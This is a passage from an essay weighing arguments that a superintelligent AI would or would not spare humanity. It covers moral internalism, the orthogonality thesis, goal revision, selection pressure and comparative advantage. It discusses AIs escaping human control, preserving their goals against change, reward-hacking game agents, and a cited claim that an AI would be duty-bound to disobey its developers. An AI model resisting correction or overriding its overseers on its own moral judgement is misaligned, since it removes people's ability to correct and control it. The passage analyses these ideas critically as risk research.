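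Conscious experience may also matter for knowing what is right. People know that pain is bad partly because they have felt it, and a superintelligence might never feel anything. It could still learn from billions of human descriptions that people hate pain, but the argument works only if it also learns that pain is bad.

### Whether knowing what is right motivates

According to the strong form of moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) adds that this motivation may be minimal. Externalists agree that most people who think stealing is wrong are reluctant to steal, but they attribute this to upbringing, sympathy or a desire to be good, which an agent might lack.

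Many internalists hold a weaker view, conditional internalism. It says that a person who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it if they meet a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Someone with severe depression might sincerely believe that they ought to visit a sick friend and feel no motivation to do so. This is a counterexample to strong internalism, but conditional internalists can accept it.

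The difference matters for AI because, as Dung points out, a superintelligence might not meet the condition. Nobody would expect a paperclip maximiser to be psychologically normal. It would be practically rational in the Humean sense, but conditional internalism would help the optimists only if the maximiser also had to be rational in the Kantian sense.

*Meta-ethics and AI* distinguishes moral motivation, the desires and impulses that push someone to act, from moral intention, and argues that an AI could intend to act morally without any such desires. An AI without feelings could therefore be reliably good if its designers gave it the right intentions. But this argument gives no reason to think that a machine would form those intentions on its own, merely by knowing what is right.

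### What philosophers believe

Dung cites results from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% anti-realism. On motivation, 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% externalism.

The argument needs both realism and internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% of metaethicists (65% × 41%) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, in which case fewer than 27% hold both. From the percentages alone, the overlap could be as small as 7%.

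Of all 1,429 philosophers who answered the question about motivation, 41% favored internalism and 39% externalism, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*. Another 12% were undecided, and 6% called the question too unclear to answer. In a comparison with the 2009 survey, support for internalism fell from 35% to 30%, while support for externalism rose from 30% to 33%.

Even the 27% figure overstates support for the argument, because the survey did not distinguish strong internalism from the conditional kind, and some of the internalists must hold the weaker, conditional view. The survey also had no question on whether moral motivation would outweigh all other motives, as Häggström's Tall Order requires. The share of experts who accept a view is at best a rough guide to how likely the view is to be true.

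Still, Häggström says we should give the Tall Order a probability between zero and one, which lowers the estimated risk from AI without removing it. If someone gives it a 20% chance, assumes that the moral truths would protect humanity, and thinks there is otherwise a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, the overall risk is 8%. Häggström's own estimate for the next hundred years is roughly 10%, even after taking the Tall Order into account.

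### The amoralist

Dung's main reply is that even strong internalism would not protect anyone. He defends this with the amoralist, a figure philosophers have long used to test internalism. An amoralist might be an ethics professor who publishes excellent papers and gives other people wise advice but feels no inclination to follow it herself.

Externalists can accept that the professor sincerely believes that lying is wrong and that she doesn't mind. Strong internalists have to deny that she is making genuine moral judgements, though Dung observes that they don't usually deny that someone could talk, write and advise as she does. Perhaps by "wrong" she means only what other people call wrong. Or perhaps she lacks the concept, as someone blind from birth might be said to lack the concept of red while knowing all about light.

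Now replace the professor with a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. The three views describe this machine differently, but none of them rules it out:

| View | Does the machine sincerely judge that killing is wrong? | Could the machine exist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong internalism | no | yes |
| Conditional internalism | possibly, if it does not meet the condition | yes |
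| Externalism | possibly | yes |

Dung takes internalism to be a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and thinks it is a mistake to treat it as a prediction about what moral judgements will cause. Nobody can be a married bachelor, but bachelors can still marry, and they stop being bachelors when they do. Similarly, a superintelligence could lack moral motivation even if strong internalism is true. We just should not credit such a machine with sincere moral judgements. Dung remarks that "this is not comforting".

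An internalist could object that Dung is now rejecting a different premise. If the machine makes no genuine moral judgements, it doesn't know that killing is wrong, which a human child knows. Such a machine is arguably not superintelligent, because a superintelligence is supposed to exceed us in practically every field, including ethics.

But this would only settle what to call the machine. It could still predict what any moral philosopher would say, design weapons and outwit every government. It would lack only the motivation that internalists require for a genuine moral judgement, and Dung stresses that this has nothing to do with how intelligent it is. People should be just as worried about building such a machine even if "superintelligence" is the wrong word for it.

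### Whether the moral motive would win

Even if a superintelligence makes sincere moral judgements and they motivate it, other desires might still override that motivation, as Bostrom argued. People who feel they ought to give more to charity often spend the money on a holiday. According to Dung, many internalists accept that other motives can outweigh the moral one.

In the worked example about the AI that produces units of something, the value it had to place on human survival before it would spare people rose sharply with what it could gain by removing them. Internalism implies at most that the AI would place some positive value on human survival, without specifying how much.

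Optimists can reply that giving in to temptation is a human weakness. People take the holiday because they are tired, impulsive or good at making excuses, and a perfectly rational mind would do whatever it judged best. This is close to what Socrates thought. But a paperclip maximiser that ignored a faint moral motive would be acting on its strongest final goal after careful thought, as instrumental rationality requires, rather than giving in to temptation as people do.

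Sekatskaya's paper has the same difficulty. She writes that recognising an obligation is very different from being unable to violate it. Free agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and they deserve praise or blame partly because they can. But she concludes that, if there are objective values and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will depart from our values only where we have got the objective ones wrong. That doesn't follow if the AI is free to do wrong, as she says it is.

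Her conclusion also implies, uncomfortably for AI developers, that an AI would have a duty to disobey them if it discovered that their values were mistaken. So if the optimists are right, a superintelligence would be good but not necessarily obedient. She expects one of the first disputes to be about the AI's own status, since developers treat it as a tool and it may regard itself as a moral agent.

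### Whether moral learning comes with general learning

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), whose work Dung discusses, suggests a different link between intelligence and morality, which doesn't depend on how moral judgement is defined. He hypothesises that learning to respond properly to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond properly to its other features depend on each other. If so, ethical responsiveness "could be a deep feature of artificial systems with high general intelligence", and engineers could not easily remove it without damaging the systems' other abilities.

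Railton supports this partly with evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. That evidence is limited, since intelligence and psychopathy are only very slightly correlated. Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his hypothesis is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but Dung recognises that it would conflict with the spirit of the thesis. If intelligent systems become moral by default, the mere possibility of an intelligent paperclip maximiser is much less worrying.

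Dung answers that a superintelligence might acquire an excellent grasp of ethics along with its other abilities and still have no motivation to act on it.

This answer works if Railton means only the ability to recognise what is morally relevant. But responding *appropriately* to someone's pain could include being moved to help. Railton's hypothesis would then be that certain motives are part of how a mind becomes generally intelligent, and the difference between motives and understanding would not refute it. Dung himself says that a successful objection to the orthogonality thesis would have to show that certain abilities require certain final goals. Read this way, Railton's hypothesis is an objection of that kind, although nobody has yet shown that it is true.

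Dung uses reinforcement learning to argue that abilities do not require particular goals. In this method, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens those that score higher under a rule that developers choose, called the reward function. Systems can become excellent at earning almost any kind of reward, as long as it comes often enough for them to learn from it. Even a large and sophisticated model can learn to pursue something as simple as points in a video game.

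Some systems have become very skilled at pursuing pointless rewards. Dung cites game-playing AIs that collected points without playing the game properly, including some that moved in circles indefinitely. Their skill did not lead them to a more sensible aim. If the reward function sets a system's final goal, these systems' goals and abilities are largely independent, much as the orthogonality thesis implies.

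That assumption is open to question. For Dung, a system has a goal if it simply behaves in a certain pattern. If having a goal takes more than that, a system might want something that merely accompanied the reward in training, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Its goal would then differ from what it was rewarded for, but this wouldn't help the optimists, because that goal could still have nothing to do with morality.

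Dung acknowledges a larger uncertainty about whether the argument extends beyond narrow skills. A game-playing system needs to be good at only one thing, whereas a superintelligence would have to solve a huge range of complicated real-world problems. Perhaps only some reward functions can produce such broad abilities, in which case needing those abilities would indirectly limit the goals a superintelligence could have. Dung also leaves open how far his argument applies to systems that learn in other ways, since it is harder to say what their final goals are, or whether they have any.

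Large language models do not settle the question. Dung counts them as evidence for his view because developers use reinforcement learning on them after the initial training on text. But much of their general ability comes from that text, which is full of human moral concerns. It is unclear whether training on data without such concerns could produce equally broad abilities.

### What a realist can still answer

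Some realists will say that pessimists have too narrow a view of reason. They see planning as only one part of a general capacity for good thinking, and think it would be odd for an AI to acquire that part alone. We can imagine a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution, but we don't expect a superintelligence to reject it. In the same way, they argue, being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser is no reason to expect one.

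An AI that rejected evolution would make mistakes about bacteria and fossils, and training would tend to correct it. But an AI that knew every moral truth and cared about none of them need not make any mistaken predictions for training to correct. Developers might notice its indifference, but only if it was already behaving badly or their tests were very good.

Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays causes a similar problem for realists, although they often cite him in their support. He has no false beliefs for greater knowledge to correct. He knows exactly how much an operation on Tuesday will hurt and that the names of the days are just a convention. If he is irrational, his fault lies in his preferences. An optimist needs a further reason to think that becoming better at predicting and planning would change what he cares about.

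A realist could more easily defend the claim that intelligent systems usually discover many moral truths and tend to care about them. Dung's main target is the stronger claim that a superintelligence would *necessarily* be good. Evidence about how real systems learn could support or undermine the weaker claim.

Häggström describes another possibility between the two extremes, which Stuart Armstrong suggested to him. Suppose that an AI's final goal can change over time and eventually settles. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the AI could settle on almost any goal. If the Tall Order holds, it would settle on the one goal that morality prescribes, whatever goal it started with. But it might be able to settle on only a limited number of goals, some good for people and some disastrous. Intelligence would then influence the AI's values, but its designers would still need to start it close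 enough to one of the good goals for it to settle there.

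## The argument that an intelligent agent would revise a harmful goal

People sometimes give up goals they have held for years, often after thinking hard about them. If the ability to reconsider goals is part of general intelligence, a superintelligence should be better at it than we are. An AI built to make paperclips might then think about that goal and drop it, even if there were no moral truths to discover.

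But a revised goal would make people safer only if it was better for them than the old one. An AI that could reject the goal of making paperclips by reasoning about it might also reject the goal of looking after humanity.

### Two senses of "intelligence" in one argument

Müller and Cannon reduce the standard argument for extinction risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
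2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that these readings use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise that an AI would escape human control refers to general intelligence like ours, only much more of it, while the premise that intelligence is compatible with any goal refers to intelligence in the narrow, instrumental sense. If so, the argument is invalid because the meaning of "intelligence" changes between its premises.

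Müller and Cannon doubt that the argument works if both premises use "intelligence" in the same sense. If both are about general intelligence, they doubt the second premise, because a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and change them. They doubt the first if both are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any human but is not dangerous, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it could not win if somebody switched it off.

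A dangerous AI has to be able to think beyond the problem it started with. Müller and Cannon think people use the same ability when they question a goal. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. If an AI could think far enough beyond a game of Go to consider killing its opponent, Müller and Cannon see no reason it would stop before asking whether winning at Go matters, because a line drawn there "seems to be arbitrary."

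They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to the commander of an army, who must keep working out what the problem is. The commander may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this example supports their opponents at least as well. The commander gives up the battle because winning the war matters more to her, so she has changed her means but not her goal. She could do this very well without ever asking whether her side should be fighting.

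### Häggström's reply

Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. When a paperclip maximiser learns physics, predicts what governments will do or plans for a shutdown, this thinking serves its goal. He can't think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

Müller and Cannon say their opponents seem to allow a superintelligent Go player to have some thoughts, such as "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but not others, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström replies that the machine could consider any thought a human can, but might not conclude that it is true. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is often no better than breaking it.

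Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a superintelligence might fail to improve its goals. It might be unable to reflect on them, or it might be able to but never do it. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revised goals. They find all four hard to believe, because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect, since we can. He also rules out that it would revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because he takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect but, because of goal-content integrity, thinks it would hardly ever revise a final goal.

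### Why an agent might keep its goal

Bostrom argues that an agent judges a change of goal by its present goal. Häggström applies this to an agent that reflects on its goal. If something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it will compare the two by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will nearly always keep its present goal.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not look beyond its narrow view and use a more fundamental measure of value. Häggström replied that if it did, its final goal had never been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch".

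This reply is true by definition, so it doesn't show which kind of goal a real AI would have. Developers might believe they had built a paperclip maximiser and then find that their machine would revise its goal.

Even a pure paperclip maximiser would sometimes change its goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and reads its source code. The captor offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser rewrites itself to care about ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip the captor can find if it refuses. The maximiser accepts because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom's 2012 paper gives other cases in which an agent might change its goals, including one where the agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as being motivated by compassion.

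In these cases the agent changes its goal because its current goal gives it a reason to, but nothing ensures that the new goal is good for people. For example, the maximiser would have started wanting staples if the captor had wanted them.

I think Häggström is right on the main point. A mind could be superb at finding unexpected means to an end and have no reason to question the end itself. But Müller and Cannon are right that the conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. It also depends on the claim that an AI intelligent enough to escape control could keep a harmful goal after reflecting on it. Goal-content integrity supports that claim only for an AI with a definite final goal.

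Human beings are poor evidence for or against the claim that an intelligent agent would revise a harmful goal. People have many desires and aren't sure which matter most, so they can use one to reconsider another, as when somebody gives up a well-paid job because they never see their children. Häggström suspects that this flexibility comes from confusion about what we want and isn't a sign of greater intelligence. His closest human example of a machine's single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

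Even if Müller and Cannon are right, people might not be much safer. They accept that a very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They end by saying they may be wrong and that the risk is worth studying.

### Goals that are too complicated to program

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an AI's goal would normally not be definite in the first place. Petersen, a philosopher, describes himself as playing devil's advocate against Bostrom and tries to use only principles that Bostrom already accepts.

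Even the goal "maximise paperclips" does not specify whether to count staples, simulated paperclips, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at once. The most important question is whether an object still counts as a paperclip if there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a paperclip maximiser is much less threatening.

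Programmers could answer only some of these questions in advance. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more things like that doesn't help much, because someone still has to specify what "like that" means. So Petersen concludes that an AI with a goal of any complexity will have to learn what its goal is.

Learning an instrumental goal is easy to understand. If mining ore leads to more paperclips, the machine keeps mining, and if not, it tries something else. Learning a *final* goal looks impossible, for a reason Petersen calls Hume's dilemma:

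- If the AI changes its final goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some further standard. That standard was its real final goal all along.
- If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary, so it hasn't learned anything.

Häggström's answer to Lindenfors relies on the first half of this dilemma.

People seem to learn what they ultimately want. In *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge stops caring about money and starts caring about good cheer, and readers think he has improved. Even if he always wanted happiness and has only found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that finding out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from finding a new goal. Some philosophers, known as specificationists, hold that reasoning about ends often consists of making an overly abstract end more specific.

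### Coherence as the standard

An AI filling in a vague goal still needs a way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Petersen proposes overall coherence, which means making all its beliefs and goals fit together as well as possible, with any of them open to revision. He hopes this avoids Hume's dilemma, because coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal.

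A goal that both required and forbade paperclips under 20 nanometres would be incoherent, so the AI would have to settle the conflict using its other beliefs and goals. If it learned that some material did not exist, it would stop wanting paperclips made of it. In a later paper, *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) compares settling such conflicts to seating guests at a wedding. Each pair of guests gets along well or badly to some degree, and the planner looks for the arrangement with the highest total compatibility, without fixing any one guest's seat first.

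Petersen considers a philosophical tradition, going back to Kant and defended more recently by Christine Korsgaard, which holds that acting on a consistent policy is enough to make an agent moral. The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Korsgaard with the example of a coherent Caligula, a version of the cruel Roman emperor who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. This Caligula has accurate beliefs and consistent plans, and he never wavers. Coherence alone does not seem to rule him out, and Petersen does not claim that it does.

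Petersen makes a stronger argument with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom thinks such a man could still be excellent at planning. Petersen answers with a more detailed version by the philosopher Sharon Street, whose character, Hortense, books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes it will no longer be a *future* Tuesday, so she will be horrified and cancel. She therefore has to arrange in advance to stop herself from cancelling, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

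Petersen says Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week, which violates Bostrom's principle of goal-content integrity. So by Bostrom's standards, her preference is more than a harmless oddity, because it makes her bad at pursuing goals.

This seems right about Hortense, but she fails because her preferences on different days conflict. Street also describes a person who feels pain on Tuesdays but is so calm that it doesn't bother him, and Petersen accepts that he could coherently be indifferent to it. A coherent mind can therefore have very strange preferences as long as they don't conflict. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips every day, so it would pass this test as easily as Caligula would.

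### From future selves to other people

Petersen's next steps are meant to close that gap. They add some beliefs that he thinks any superintelligence would have about what it is to be one agent and not another:

1. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves, because they will carry out its plans.
2. Software can copy itself, split, and exchange memories and skills. So for an AI there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant that pursues the same goal. Bostrom makes a similar point when he says that such agents might be better identified by their goals than by their bodies or memories.
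3. The AI directs its successors towards its goals, so it must also see that its predecessors directed it towards theirs. These predecessors include the humans who designed it.
4. An AI that is still working out what "paperclip" means will therefore ask why its designers wanted paperclips. They wanted useful ones, and a paperclip is no use if everyone is dead.
5. The designers might have been malicious, but their goals also developed out of other people's, and there is no sharp line there either. The AI ends up looking for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks reasoning of that kind plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

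The first two steps are fairly convincing for software, but the third is much weaker. An agent has an obvious reason to want its successors to share its goals, because that makes the goals more likely to be achieved. It has no matching reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. For example, a daughter may understand that her mother wants her to take over the family bakery and still choose another career.

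Evolution is a similar case. In a loose sense, it shaped us to leave as many descendants as possible. Many people know this and still use contraception, which doesn't seem incoherent.

Petersen could reply that the daughter already knows what she wants, whereas the AI is still finding out, so its designers' intentions are among its best evidence about its goal. That is a good reply if the AI treats its goal as "whatever my designers meant". But the AI would do that only if its training had given it such a goal, and then the designers' choice of goal, rather than coherence, would be protecting people.

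Identifying agents by their goals also raises a problem. If a shared goal is what makes the AI and its designers part of one continuing project, they are part of it only if the AI already shares the designers' goal. Petersen says there may be no fact about whether it does while it is still learning. That may be true, but two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do.

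The last step faces an old objection, which Petersen acknowledges. If I endure something unpleasant for my future self, I get the benefit later, but if I do it for a stranger, I don't. Parfit tried to weaken the objection by arguing that the boundary between one person and another is less deep than we think, and Petersen expects software that can be duplicated to make this vivid. But if this convinced Caligula that there is no deep difference between himself and his victims, he might equally start to pity them or decide that he should suffer too.

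Blurring the boundaries between agents, like Singer's escalator, can only extend concern that an agent already has. A machine that values its own survival only as a means of making paperclips has no such concern to extend to others.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. He also made an exception for simple goals. If somebody could specify one kind of paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and dimensions, and this was enough to drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". Four years later he called the comfort his argument offered "pretty cold".

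### What a vague goal leaves to protect

Petersen's argument is still a problem for goal-content integrity. If an agent doesn't know exactly what its goal is, it can't always tell whether a change would abandon the goal or only clarify it. An AI that decided flimsy paperclips don't count would not be abandoning its original goal, because it had no settled view on them before.

But even a vague goal rules out many interpretations. No reasonable clarification of "paperclip" would make it mean "human happiness". The AI could switch between the possible meanings of its goal and still resist changing the goal to anything else, so whether people survive would depend on which meanings the goal allowed at the start.

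Bostrom describes an AI that could learn its goal in this way. It considers many possible goals, estimates how likely each is to be the right one, and acts on the weighted average. In one of his examples, the right goal is written on a piece of paper in a sealed envelope. Petersen observes that such an AI would have little incentive to harm people while it was finding out, since it would think that doing so probably conflicted with the goal in the envelope. In Bostrom's view, the AI's final goal never changes, and the AI only learns more about what that goal is.

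However, uncertainty doesn't always make an AI cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is unsure whether "paperclip" means any suitably bent wire or only a clip that somebody could use. If it turned the whole world into bent wire, it would make 1,000 objects but leave nobody to use them, so they would count only under the first meaning. If it left people alone, it would make 100 usable clips, which count under either meaning. If the AI gives the first meaning a 40% probability, destroying the world has an expected value of 400 paperclips and restraint has an expected value of 100, so it destroys the world. It would spare people only if that probability were below 10%. The AI would do better still to find out which meaning was right before it acted, which might give people some time.

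An AI that can adjust its goals might adjust them in a convenient direction. In a 2020 paper, Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. A thinkful wisher comes to want things as they already are, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. If an AI had the goal of protecting people and found it difficult, it could make its beliefs and goals more coherent by caring less about people.

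In the same paper, Petersen accepts that nobody can seek coherence for its own sake, because there has to be something to make coherent, and that we would not want a superintelligence to learn just any complex goal. He proposes giving it several simple rewards that would blend into one richer goal, much as hunger, affection and other drives combine in humans. Whoever chose the rewards would still have to supply the friendly content.

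### Whether intelligence brings its own values

The arguments so far are about how thinking would affect a goal that an agent already has. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen doubts that a mind with only one goal could become intelligent, because it would not know what to pay attention to.

In AI, the difficulty of working out which possibilities are relevant is called the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 4 × 10^88 possible games to compare. The real world is far less orderly than chess. Heylighen argues that animals can pick out what is relevant because evolution gave them a huge collection of overlapping values, such as fear, curiosity and a dislike of bitter tastes. He thinks an AI that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would have too many possibilities to compare,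 and could never even list all the obstacles in its way, from termites to sunspots.

This is a strong argument against a perfect maximiser, but a dangerous AI wouldn't have to be perfect. Chess programs can't search 4 × 10^88 games either, and they still beat every human. Petersen's 2020 paper describes how AlphaZero learned, by playing against itself, to value its queen more than its knights. It had acquired a rule about what matters, but it would still give up the queen whenever that won the game. A paperclip maximiser could learn thousands of such rules and treat them all as means to making paperclips. It would only have to deal with the most important obstacles, and people who could switch it off might be among them.

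Heylighen also argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is…" will almost certainly write something like "wrong", because that is how people finish such sentences. If asked to design a very productive paperclip factory, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes that a plausible next step.

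This gives some reason to expect concern for humans, which the other arguments in this section mostly don't. But the concern comes from human writing, not from intelligence itself, and that writing also contains plenty of cruelty and conquest. A language model can also write a convincing villain. Heylighen himself says the values in a model's answers depend on context and may be inconsistent between conversations. He thinks developers still need safeguards against users with bad intentions.

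Like Pinker, he traces the urge to dominate to natural selection, and he is calm about AI because it did not evolve this way. But if machines had to compete to survive, and their intelligence and values developed together, his theory suggests that those values would be bad for us.

### Selection pressure

Other writers have used natural selection to argue that an AI would lose a pointless goal. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an online essay, compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a while, but the slightest disturbance will eventually knock it over. The essay argues that an AI that puts effort into making useless paperclips will be outcompeted by AIs that put all their effort into surviving, until only the survival-focused AIs are left.

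If this is correct, an AI that only wants to make paperclips is not a lasting danger, but the AIs that outcompete it would care only about their own survival. They would have no affection for people and might have good reason to fear them.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that an AI which keeps improving itself would stay tied to some crude goal it happened to pick up in training. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it predicts that competition will favour minds that value intelligence itself. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality.

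One reason is that a crude goal is hard to maintain. "Paperclip" is a human concept for an object of a certain size and use. An AI would have to keep translating the concept into new terms as its understanding of physics changed, and it would have to resist changes to itself that might make it more adaptable. A rival without this burden could overtake it. The author also argues that goals broaden as intelligence grows, citing humans, whose ancestral urges to explore and gain status have somehow led to rockets, Antarctic expeditions and abstract mathematics.

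An obvious reply is that a paperclip maximiser would make itself more intelligent first, if that were the best way to get more paperclips, and make the paperclips later. The author answers that this doesn't settle which kind of mind would last longer under competition. That is fair, but remembering what a paperclip is might take only a tiny share of the resources of a mind able to run a civilisation. One reader also doubted that competition favours intelligence so strongly, given how successful ants are. Huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves quickly might beat a few brilliant ones.

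Selection also needs competitors, so an AI that defeated all its rivals early could keep a crude goal. The author treats this as the strongest objection, and replies that even an AI with no rivals would have to keep thinking hard to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for surprises. That is no doubt true, but an AI could need intelligence for these tasks and still use it to make paperclips.

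The argument also does not refute the orthogonality thesis as its defenders usually state it. Arbital's strong form of the thesis holds that the existence of an intelligent agent with a given goal poses no difficulty beyond working out how to pursue that goal. Such an agent could exist and still lose in competition with others. The post is better understood as a prediction about which minds will last. According to the post, results that would count against this prediction include increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets even as their basic concepts change, and agents with narrow goals regularly beating intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments.

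If the prediction is right and an AI comes to value intelligence above everything else, it would want energy and computing hardware, and people live on land and use power that could supply both. The author says a superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive". It would make little difference to people whether the AI replaced them with paperclips or with computers.

### Whether more complicated goals would help

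A more modest hope is that a mind with many goals would be less extreme than a mind with one. Heylighen argues that competing values limit one another, because a plan that looks ideal by one standard usually looks bad by another. Any agent pursuing a goal in a complicated world also has to rank its intermediate steps and weigh the risks of each, which some people see as the beginnings of morality.

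But the ranking comes from the goal. A paperclip maximiser may decide it ought not to gamble its whole stock on a risky new factory, which is a sort of prudence but involves no concern for anybody.

Giving an AI many goals protects people only if harming them would frustrate at least one of those goals. An AI that cared about mathematics, symmetry, rare metals and many other things could be subtle and hard to predict and still wipe out humanity without giving up anything it wanted. In the earlier worked example, an AI spared people if the value it placed on their survival, *w*, was high enough. An AI with many goals may be more likely to have a *w* above zero, especially if it learned those goals from people.

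## The argument that sparing humans would serve the AI's own interests

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them out of self-interest. Humans might be useful to it or have something to trade. Fighting them might use up a lot of its resources, and the rest of space holds far more resources than the Earth.

### Whether humans would be useful

Species that could harm each other sometimes do better by living side by side, which biologists call mutualism. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among them, although a wolf could easily take one of their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and hunt rodents, which seem easier to catch near the monkeys. Mutualism can also work when one side is much stronger. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but they need the bees to pollinate crops.

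An AI that still depended on human workers would have a similar reason to keep people. But bees are useful to us only because nobody has built a cheaper pollinator, and horses were useful only until people had cars. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the number of horses then fell dramatically, and that the remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into better trading partners.

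Even if the AI had no use for people now, it might keep them in case it found one later. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that a superintelligence may not yet know which of the Earth's resources it will need, so a rational and patient one would keep its options open. *Epistle to the successor*, a letter addressed to a future AI, similarly argues that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now. The letter adds that the AI might be able to bring humanity back after destroying it, but that this would probably take a lot of resources, and the revived humans would be much less inclined to trust it.

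However, an AI could preserve most of its options while keeping few people alive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that humans will turn out to be worth 1,000 units to it. Keeping them is worth 10 units on average. If detailed records and a few thousand captives would preserve nine-tenths of that value, keeping everyone else adds only one unit. Gans acknowledges that the AI might use "some other control mechanisms" on people, though he thinks we probably wouldn't notice.

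Even if the AI did not value humans, someone else might. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store the contents of people's brains and sell them to aliens, though few people who hope a superintelligence will leave us alone have that outcome in mind.

### Whether trade would protect people

A machine that does everything better than humans could still gain from trading with them. The economist David Ricardo showed in the early 19th century that two parties can both benefit from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in what they have to give up to produce each thing. Economists call this comparative advantage.

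Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of X or 100 units of Y, while a person can make one unit of X or two of Y. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up one unit of X for each unit of Y it makes, while the person gives up only half a unit. If they trade at 0.75 X per Y, the person can spend the hour making two Y and exchange them for 1.5 X, rather than making just one X. The AI would have given up two X to make those two Y itself, so it saves 0.5 X.

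Now suppose that the land that feeds the person would yield the AI five X in that hour if the AI took it over:

| What the AI does | AI's gain in the hour | What the person ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the person | nothing | 1 X |
| Trades at 0.75 X for each Y | 0.5 X | 1.5 X |
| Pushes the price down to 0.5 X | 1 X | 1 X |
| Takes the land | 5 X | nothing |

Taking the land is worth ten times as much to the AI as trading at the agreed price, and five times as much as the best deal it could negotiate. Trade would be better for the AI only if the land was worth very little to it or taking the land would take a lot of resources. The gain from trade would also have to outweigh the trouble of dealing with people, who think slowly and might cheat.

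Ricardo's reasoning is correct, but it compares trading with not trading and assumes that each side keeps what it owns. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that comparative advantage did not stop horses from being sent to glue factories after cars arrived, and did not guarantee that Europeans could profit more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

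Even an AI that respected property might leave many people destitute. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. In the example, a tenant who earned 1.5 X an hour could not outbid an AI willing to pay nearly five X for the same land. A landowner could live well on that rent, but her income would come from owning the land rather than from her skill at making Y.

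Some economists are more hopeful because AI has limits of its own. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* says that humans are short of time while AI is short of computing power, and that this difference is enough to preserve a role for humans. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Smith, an economics writer, says that comparative advantage works only if something limits AI in particular, such as a shortage of chips. An AI short of chips would gain nothing by taking land and energy from people, because it would have no spare chips to run on them. In the example, the five X would fall to zero and trade would be the better choice.

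But a superintelligence could presumably make more chips. Smith says that depends on the technology, and suggests that governments could protect human jobs by limiting the energy that goes to data centres. This might work while governments could enforce the limit, but they couldn't enforce it against an AI that had escaped human control. If such an AI could do everything people do with fewer physical resources than people need to stay alive, humans would have a comparative advantage "only in theory", as a commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* writes.

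### Whether conflict would cost too much

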